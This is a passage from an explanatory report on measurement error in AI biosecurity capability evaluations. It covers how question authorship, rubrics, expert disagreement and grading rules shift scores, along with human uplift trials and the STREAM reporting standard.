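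Moderate differences between estimates could still change a decision. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that they would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The experts' two medians differ by only 2,000 deaths, or about $18 billion at the same value per life. This comparison is rough, because the difference between the medians isn't necessarily the median of the experts' individual differences. Someone who applied the financial test could accept the same evaluation results as Righetti and reach the opposite conclusion about severe harm.

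The thresholds also depend on expert ratings. An AI system would pass the planning threshold only if judges chosen by the US national security community gave the graduates' plans an average of at least 7 out of 9. Suppose three judges would each give a 7. Replacing one with a judge who scored a point lower would reduce the average to 6.7, below the threshold.

### More detailed rubrics

A more precise rubric can reduce disagreement. In the psychiatrists' argument about disclaimers, a single line stating whether an answer must explicitly remind the user that it comes from an AI would probably have removed much of the disagreement. Jafari and colleagues consider the dispute irreducible, and as a dispute about values it may be, but raters can apply a clear rule consistently without sharing the same values.

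The drawback is that whoever writes the rule settles the dispute, and the agreement statistics no longer show that experts disagreed. A very precise rule can also measure the wrong thing. If a rubric gives a point to any answer about dense bread that mentions rising time, two bakers will agree almost perfectly on which answers earn the point, but both will have to give it to a model that wrongly recommends a shorter rise.

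The choice of weights raises the same issue. In Reflection AI's trial, 80% of a plan's score came from how many of the rubric's 14 criteria it met, weighted by importance, and 20% from how far it got through the stages in order. Suppose one plan meets half of the criteria by weight but fails at the first stage, while another meets 30% and gets 60% of the way through. The first scores 40 and the second 36, but if the two parts counted equally, the first would score 25 and the second 45. Experts who agree on every criterion might still disagree about which plan is more dangerous, depending on whether they think an attacker could get help with the missing steps.

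Rubrics are still useful because without them nobody can tell whether two experts were judging the same thing. If several experts first score a sample without the detailed rules, the evaluator can see which rules changed the result and in which direction.

### Letting experts revise

In a Delphi panel, experts give their estimates anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. The anonymity gives junior researchers less reason to defer to famous ones.

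Righetti's review came close to this. Participants had about five hours for their first estimates, then saw a summary of everyone's results and reasons and could change their answers. Righetti also alerted people whose responses had clear errors or inconsistencies, which was probably the most useful part of the process because misunderstandings can look like deep disagreements. An expert who mistakenly thought the question covered ten years would give an answer about ten times too high, and could correct it in minutes.

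Experts may converge because they dislike being outliers. Suppose three bakers put the chance that a novice can fix his loaf at 20%, 30% and 80%, and after one round the third baker comes down to 40%. The panel's estimate has improved if she had misread the question, but the panel has lost its most valuable opinion if she was the only one who knew an easy fix. The final figures are the same in both cases. Publishing the first-round estimates and the reasons for each change would let readers tell which had happened.

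Individual virologists often miss the consensus, so pooling judgements can also change a pass mark. In 2025, OpenAI put the 80th percentile of individual experts on its tacit-knowledge questions at 63% and the experts' consensus score at 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, before any allowance for refusals, which is just above the individual mark and well below the consensus score. A panel that discussed its answers would set a standard closer to the consensus score.

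### Publishing the disagreement

Developers can also report the disagreement without resolving it. Anthropic did this when three chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 conflicting ratings, whose average would not have matched any of the experts' opinions.

In 2025, OpenAI published a different kind of disagreement, with outside reviewers who had examined its tests of the open model gpt-oss. The reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the requirements for OpenAI's "High" level because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test provided a unique signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. GPT-6 Astra later failed only ProtocolQA, so under the reviewers' proposal it would have passed every remaining set. A reader who knows about the dispute will give that failure less weight.

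Publishing dissent preserves information that averaging loses, but it doesn't show who is right. It also lets readers pick whichever expert they already agree with. On a panel of three, colleagues may be able to guess who wrote an anonymous dissent, which could discourage experts from dissenting.

When experts disagree, a developer needs a rule for combining their votes, and that rule can affect the result more than the experts do. Suppose each of three experts independently has a 20% chance of calling a particular answer uplift. If one vote is enough, the answer counts as uplift 49% of the time. If the rule requires a majority, that falls to 10%, and if it requires all three votes, to less than 1%. A cautious developer might reasonably let one vote trigger further tests and require a majority for anything more drastic. It should choose the rule before seeing the votes.

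### Checking what the model made

The most reliable way to avoid disagreement between raters is to use a scoring method that doesn't need them. Liu and colleagues recommend having the model produce something that software can check, and they do this in ABC-Bench. In one task, an AI agent writes a program for a laboratory robot that mixes liquids to join pieces of DNA, a routine technique. The scoring software checks whether the program runs, uses the right equipment and volumes, and keeps the mixture at the right temperature for the right time. Anyone who runs the same check on the same program should get the same score.

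Liu and colleagues also tested whether these skills carry over to a real laboratory. An assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high photographs of a robot and details of the samples, then ran the programs the model wrote. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts joined the DNA correctly. The model did better than it had in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because the assistant kept passing error messages back until the program ran, whereas in the test the model didn't always check its own work. So the test score, though objective, probably understated how much the model could help someone who gives it error messages to fix.

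Someone also has to decide what the grading software gives credit for. Liu and colleagues give partial credit for each requirement a solution meets. When Reflection AI used another ABC-Bench task, designing DNA fragments, it gave credit only to solutions that passed all four checks. A solution that passed three would score 75% if each check earned equal credit, but zero under Reflection AI's rule. Beam passed on 23 of its 28 completed attempts (82%), which isn't comparable with a partial-credit score on the same task.

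For a more sensitive task that had no purely mechanical check, Reflection AI used a jury of three language models with a rubric. Beam often proposed approaches that the rubric didn't cover, and earned little or no credit for them. These low scores may well have been correct. But a jury that follows a rubric closely will also tend to reject good ideas that its writers never thought of, and a strong model is more likely to have such ideas.

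Automatic checks suit code and DNA sequences better than advice. They settle whether the model's work was correct, which is probably the question experts find easiest to agree on, but leave the other three to human judgement. For example, a thermometer can confirm that the middle of a loaf reached 95 °C, but not whether the baker needed the model's help or could have done just as well with a recipe book.

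## Measuring how much a score depends on its authors

An evaluator who records each question's author can estimate how much a score would change with different authors. The calculation is simple, but it requires questions from several authors, and it can't show whose questions best reflect the real risk. To learn that, the evaluator has to compare scores on each author's questions with what people achieve when they use the model.

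### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose several bakers each write questions about bread, and several models answer all of them. One model's score on one question has four parts:

*X* = *θ* + *α* + *γ* + *ε*

*X* is the score, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *θ* is the model's ability, meaning its average score on all the questions that suitable authors might write. *α* is the author effect, meaning how much easier this author's questions are than other authors' for all models. *γ* is the interaction between author and model. It is positive if, for example, the author relies on a textbook that this model happened to learn well. *ε* is item noise, which includes differences among one author's questions and any luck in the model's answer.

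This approach comes from generalizability theory, which was first developed for testing people. Researchers use the theory to estimate how far a score would hold up under other conditions they consider equally acceptable (*How many prompts, models, and runs?*, 2026). Here, the condition that changes is who wrote the questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to AI tests graded by language models, and credits Cronbach and colleagues (1972) and Brennan (2001).

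If *A* authors write *n* questions each, the variance of a model's average score is

V(authors)/*A* + V(items)/(*A* × *n*)

V(authors) is the variance between authors, which for a single model combines *α* and *γ*. V(items) is the variance among questions by the same author. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. The formula assumes that the authors are independent draws from a large pool of people who could have written the questions.

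Suppose V(authors) is 0.01, so that a model's average typically varies by 10 percentage points from one author to another, and V(items) is 0.20. These figures fit a model that gets 70% of questions right, because the total variance of its right-or-wrong answers is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

| Authors | Questions each | Author part | Item part | Standard error | Standard error if authorship is ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
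| 5 | 40 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 5.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 200 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 4.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |

A set of 200 questions written by twenty authors gives a more precise score than a set of 1,000 written by five. Adding authors helps more because *A* divides both parts of the variance, while *n* divides only the item part. With five authors, the standard error can't fall below 4.5 points, however many questions they write. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in model-written tests, where adding generators reduced the bias but adding questions didn't.

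Finding and vetting an expert is expensive, so it may be best to have each author write more than one question. If recruiting an author costs as much as *k* questions, the standard error for a given budget is lowest when each author writes about √(*k* × V(items)/V(authors)) questions. Suppose recruitment costs $1,100 per author and each question costs $55, as in WMDP. Then *k* is 20, and each author should write about 20 questions. A budget of $22,000 would pay for ten such authors and give a standard error of 4.5 points. The same budget spent on five authors with 60 questions each would give a standard error of 5.2 points.

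By this standard, SecureBio's virology test has a good design. If its 68 contributors wrote equal shares of the final 322 questions, each wrote about five. With the variances in the example, the standard error would then be 2.8 points, compared with 2.5 if authorship is ignored. BioTIER, the refusal test with 542 prompts by 15 specialists, would have a standard error of 3.2 points even though it has more prompts. But equal contributions are a generous assumption. If five of the virologists had written half of SecureBio's questions, its standard error would rise to about 3.4 points.

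### Estimating the author effect from scores

The variance of 0.01 is invented, but an evaluator can estimate the real figure from a model's average score on each author's questions. Suppose five bakers write 40 questions each, and a model gets 21, 24, 28, 29 and 34 of them right. The variance of the five averages is about 0.015. Item noise alone would produce 0.20/40 = 0.005, which leaves about 0.01 for differences between authors.

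An evaluator who wants only the standard error can skip that step. The five averages have a standard deviation of 12.4 points, and dividing this by √5 gives 5.6 points, close to the figure in the table. The calculation takes a minute in a spreadsheet if someone recorded who wrote each question.

Five authors are too few to estimate the variance between authors with any confidence. Even without item noise, an estimated spread of 10 points would be compatible with a true spread of anywhere from 6 to 29. With twenty authors, the range would be about 8 to 15. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes a similar problem in comparing AI systems. A study may contain tens of thousands of graded answers but only a handful of systems, so it measures the noise far more precisely than the real differences between systems, which it measures poorly.

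Running the same questions again also doesn't show how much a score depends on who wrote them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that when models grade essays and similar work, agreement between repeated runs shows only that the same grader with the same instructions would give the same scores. The small error margins that evaluators sometimes publish can have the same limitation. SecureBio reported that the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the virology test, after at least ten runs. With about 300 questions, the choice of questions alone would produce a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the 0.3 presumably describes variation between runs. Questions from a new set of virologists could easily have produced a score several points higher or lower.

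The interaction between author and model matters most when an evaluator compares models. If two models take the same test, an author who writes easy questions raises both scores, and the effect cancels out of the gap between them. An author whose questions suit one model better still distorts the gap. Suppose 0.004 of the 0.01 author variance is interaction, and 0.08 of the item variance is specific to each model. With five authors writing 40 questions each, the gap has a standard error of 4.9 points. It would be 7.7 points if the models had taken separate tests by different authors.

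In generalizability theory, the error in a comparison is called "relative" and the error in a single score "absolute". A developer who fixes a pass mark in advance must account for absolute error, which is larger. Basing the pass mark on the scores of experts who answered the same questions removes only part of this error.

*γ* may well be large. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed five models on four safety benchmarks, with four versions of the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, so how a model compared with the others depended heavily on the benchmark. Benchmarks differ in subject and format as well as authorship, so the 59% isn't an estimate of the author effect. The study was also too small to show whether the combined scores were reliable. Its interval for reliability ran from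 0 (useless) to 0.88 (very good).

### Errors that every author shares

The formula measures only disagreement between authors, so it misses errors they all share. Suppose a shared error raises the score by 8 points. With five authors and 40 questions each, the typical total error is √(8² + 5.5²) = 9.7 points. With twenty authors and 10 questions each, it is 8.9. With a thousand authors it would still be 8.0, even though the formula would give a standard error of about half a point.

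The true standard error is also larger when authors share a supplier. If all twenty authors work for one supplier, and scores typically vary by 6 points between suppliers, the true standard error is 7.1 points instead of 3.9.

### An experiment that would isolate authorship

Existing tests differ in so many ways that comparing their scores reveals little about how much the choice of author matters. A better experiment would have experts, non-experts and language models write questions for the same list of tasks, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and time. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each question would check them all by the same rules. Several models would then answer every set of questions, and a group of people would do the same to provide a human baseline for each set.

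The results might look like this for bread:

| | Bakers' questions | Beginners' questions | Questions by model A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 55% | 65% | 70% |

Both models score 10 points higher on the beginners' questions than on the bakers', which is an author effect. Model B leads by 5 points on human-written questions but trails by 5 on those written by model A, which is an interaction between author and model. If the pass mark were 58%, both models would pass on the beginners' questions and fail on the bakers'.

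Each group needs many authors, because one baker might write hard questions for reasons unrelated to being a baker. With the variances used earlier, 20 authors per group writing 40 questions each would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points between two groups. Using the same tasks for everyone should improve that chance, since differences between tasks would partly cancel. The experiment could still miss a 5-point gap, which would be enough to move some models across a pass mark.

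Finding 20 independent language models is harder than finding 20 bakers. Asking one model for questions 20 times is more like having one author write a lot, and models from the same company may write questions in much the same way. With seven different models instead of 20, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more between the models and the bakers.

Strict common rules could also hide differences between the groups. If every question has to use correct technical terms, for example, the beginners will write more like bakers. Researchers could therefore add a looser version in which each group works as it normally would. Developers could use its results to predict what they would get from hiring each group, while the strict version would measure the effect of authorship itself. In both versions, the researchers should score the questions before and after screening,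 since a severe screen can remove most of the difference between groups.

Several projects have carried out part of this experiment:

| Project | Authors | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 review of Anthropic's model-written tests | People and language models | Tested attitudes, and the original sets covered different topics |
| Xu and colleagues | Three language models | Tested translation, with no human authors |
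| Biothreat Benchmark Generation | Experts and non-experts, working on the same tasks | One tested model, and no scores by author |
| AILuminate | Three suppliers with equal shares | Tested compliance, and no scores by supplier |

None of these projects measured how authorship affects capability scores on hazardous questions. The biothreat project comes closest. If its records still link each prompt to the people who wrote the original query, its researchers could run several models on the 1,010 prompts and publish the average scores for prompts from experts and from non-experts. Editors reworded some of the queries, so the comparison would probably understate the difference between the two groups.

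An easier option is to run the full experiment on ordinary laboratory problems. The researchers could publish every question, and models would be unlikely to refuse. The result might not apply to weapons questions, where authors have to leave out some information and models may refuse to write questions at all. But if authorship changed scores a lot even on harmless material, developers would have good reason to check for the same effect in their private question sets.

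### Comparing question scores with human results

Even this experiment wouldn't show whose questions best indicate how much the model helps a real beginner. If a model scores 50% on bakers' questions and 60% on beginners', either score could be the better guide. To find out, an evaluator needs a result that doesn't depend on a question writer, such as whether people bake better bread with the model's help.

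The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides results of this kind. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to learn to use a pipette accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. The researchers gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and made them pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Instruments measured the results, and the staff who assessed them didn't know which participants had used models. The trial had no answer key, so an author's mistakes in one could not have affected the results.

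The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and SecureBio's virology test, so the trial is a fairly direct check on whether good scores on expert-written questions translate into help for beginners. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before the trial, the researchers made an assumption about this share in order to decide how many people they needed, and a separate panel of experts and superforecasters predicted it:

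| | Internet only | Internet and models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Both predictions were that models would more than double the completion rate, and the trial found no such improvement. But if models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

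Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could be due to chance (*P* = 0.059). When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. A test that records only whether someone finishes can therefore miss help that gets them further along.

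Hong and colleagues suggest that expert-written questions overstate how useful models are to beginners, who may not notice when an answer is wrong. The trial is consistent with this, but it didn't vary who wrote the questions, and there are other explanations. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although most of SecureBio's virology questions include one. A beginner who doesn't show the model a photograph of the failed experiment won't get the help the test measures. Both groups also rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands.

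The trial also suggests that experts can misjudge which steps are hard. Beginners were much better at growing cells than the researchers had expected, even without models. The researchers had thought beginners would struggle because the work relies on skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. An expert who chooses question topics by guessing where beginners get stuck could make the same mistake. The questions would then cover a step that people can manage anyway and neglect one where they need help.

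The models' help was also uneven. They provided usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. People with models requested their first materials sooner than people without them, but were about as likely to request the right ones. A question about why an experiment failed wouldn't reveal this weakness, because somebody has already chosen the materials.

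### The computer-based study

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without a science or engineering background answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some Python experience worked on longer tasks, usually one each. The researchers assigned each person in this second group to one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

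The 4.16-fold improvement that Zhang and colleagues report has a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is still a large improvement, and people with models did better on seven of the eight question sets. The four sets below show how much the benefit varied:

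| Question set | Internet only | With models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

SecureBio produced or helped to produce all four sets, so a change of supplier can't explain why the results range from a fivefold improvement to none. The most likely explanation for the last row is that the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, so models had less to add. The eight sets differ in subject, format and difficulty as well as authorship, so the study can't separate the effect of authorship from the effects of those other differences.

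A model's score also didn't reliably predict how well people scored when using it. On the human-pathogen questions, people with models scored 41.3%, almost the same as the models' average alone. On SecureBio's molecular biology questions, models scored 49.2% alone, but people using them scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, people with models outscored even the best model. Assuming that people would score half as high as the model they used would have been about right for the molecular biology questions but far too low for the other two sets.

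Unlike the laboratory trial, this study doesn't independently check the questions, because the researchers scored people with the same answer keys they used for models. If an author had written about something no attacker needs, or got an answer wrong, the error would have affected both scores. The study is good evidence that beginners can get correct answers to hard questions from a model, but whether those answers would help them do anything depends on whether the authors chose the right questions.

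In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) broadly conclude that models help with desk work but not with laboratory work. They also warn against comparing the sizes of the effects directly, because the studies measure such different things. Answering one question correctly is much easier than completing three laboratory tasks in a row. If a model raised the chance of success at each task from 40% to 50%, it would raise the chance of completing all three from 6.4% to 12.5%, and a trial with 77 people per group would probably miss the difference.

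Newer models have also overtaken those in the two studies, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, the laboratory trial understates the risk because experts exaggerate how much hands-on knowledge people need and newer models can guide a user accurately through a hazardous procedure. Accurate guidance doesn't guarantee that a beginner will succeed, but a finding about o3 offers little reassurance about a model that scores much higher.

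### Testing which questions predict best

If researchers knew how question scores relate to human results, they could estimate the effect of a new model without running another eight-week trial. Neither study can establish this relationship, because participants could choose among several models and the researchers analysed all the models together. A direct test would give each group of people a different model and compare the groups' results with the models' scores on questions written by experts, non-experts and language models. It would show whose questions best predict human results, and therefore which authors to hire.

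This would be expensive. Researchers need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of telling a completion rate of 10% from one of 20%, so a study of five models would need about 1,000 people. Even then, five models are too few to establish a modest correlation, because a correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 before it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Shorter tasks would make the study cheaper. Counting the steps that each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did, provides more information than recording only whether they finish. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring separately how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the work and recover from failure. Researchers could then check, for example, whether experts' troubleshooting questions predict troubleshooting, even if they predict planning poorly.

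### What STREAM asks developers to report

Outsiders can calculate an author effect only if developers publish enough about their tests. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for chemical and biological question sets. A report can meet each one partly, by giving a minimum of information, or fully. The criteria that bear most on human judgement are:

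| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer key or rubric | Qualifications and affiliation of the people who made it, or the designers' institutions for an unmodified public test | Quality checks and treatment of ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Qualifications, affiliation, instructions, and whether they knew whose answers they were grading | Number, recruitment, graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
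| Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A suitable statistic, such as Cohen's kappa |
| Automated grader | The model, its instructions, and whether anyone checked its grades | Changes to the model, a sample prompt, and how well its grades matched others |
| Human baseline | Number of people, qualifications, scores, time allowed and resources | Recruitment, uncertainty, incentives and time actually spent |

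Details about baselines can change how a result looks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models beat the experts on the virology questions, 27.7% to 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the result less impressive.

STREAM includes much less about the people who write the questions. It covers whoever made the answer key or rubric, who will often be the same people, but not how many authors there were, how many questions each one wrote or how scores varied between them. McCaslin and colleagues mention question writers' experience as an example of the concrete detail they prefer to vague descriptions, but they didn't make it a separate criterion. A developer can also meet the uncertainty criterion with an interval based on repeated runs of the same questions, which would leave out the author effect.

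This omission could matter a lot for a set of 60 questions, such as OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. With the variances used earlier, the standard error would be 5.9 points if 60 people had written one question each, and 11.5 points if one person had written them all. A report could get full marks under STREAM without including enough information for readers to know which case is closer to the truth.

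McCaslin and colleagues reasonably wanted to avoid burdening developers unnecessarily, but this information would fit in two sentences. A bread test might report: "Twelve bakers wrote 20 questions each. The model's average score ranged from 48% to 81% across bakers, with a standard deviation of 10 points." A reader could then calculate a standard error of 10/√12, or 2.9 points. These sentences don't identify any author or reveal any question. A developer that still considered them too sensitive could use STREAM's existing alternative of showing the details to an independent body and publishing that body's confirmation.

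### How far developers comply

Developers' reports published before STREAM fell well short of that standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none.

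Results for individual tests were worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for the long-form questions, where scores depend most on the rubric and the grader. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three reviewers had helped to write STREAM, the standard they were applying, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

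The reports often omitted different things. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology score but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a baseline but no intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly match them on the others. Google DeepMind's report had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it might have reached expert level.

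Changes to a test's format could be just as misleading. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks a single answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that o3, the newer model, was no better at virology than o1.

None of the three reports gave an example question, which is the simplest way to let outsiders judge an author's work. Anthropic's report described one private set only as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them, so a reader couldn't tell whether they tested memory or planning. The report had room for examples. It ran to 122 pages, 36 of them on the most serious risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Security is a better reason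 than space for leaving questions out, but a developer can black out the sensitive words and still show what kind of question it is.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and some reports from 2026 support this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how scores change with the amount of reasoning the model does. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra gives the number of questions, the answer format and the pass mark for its main biology tests, and shows how much refusals affect the scores. With those figures, a reader can calculate the item part of the standard error. To calculate the author part, the reader would also need the number of question authors and the model's average score on each author's questions.
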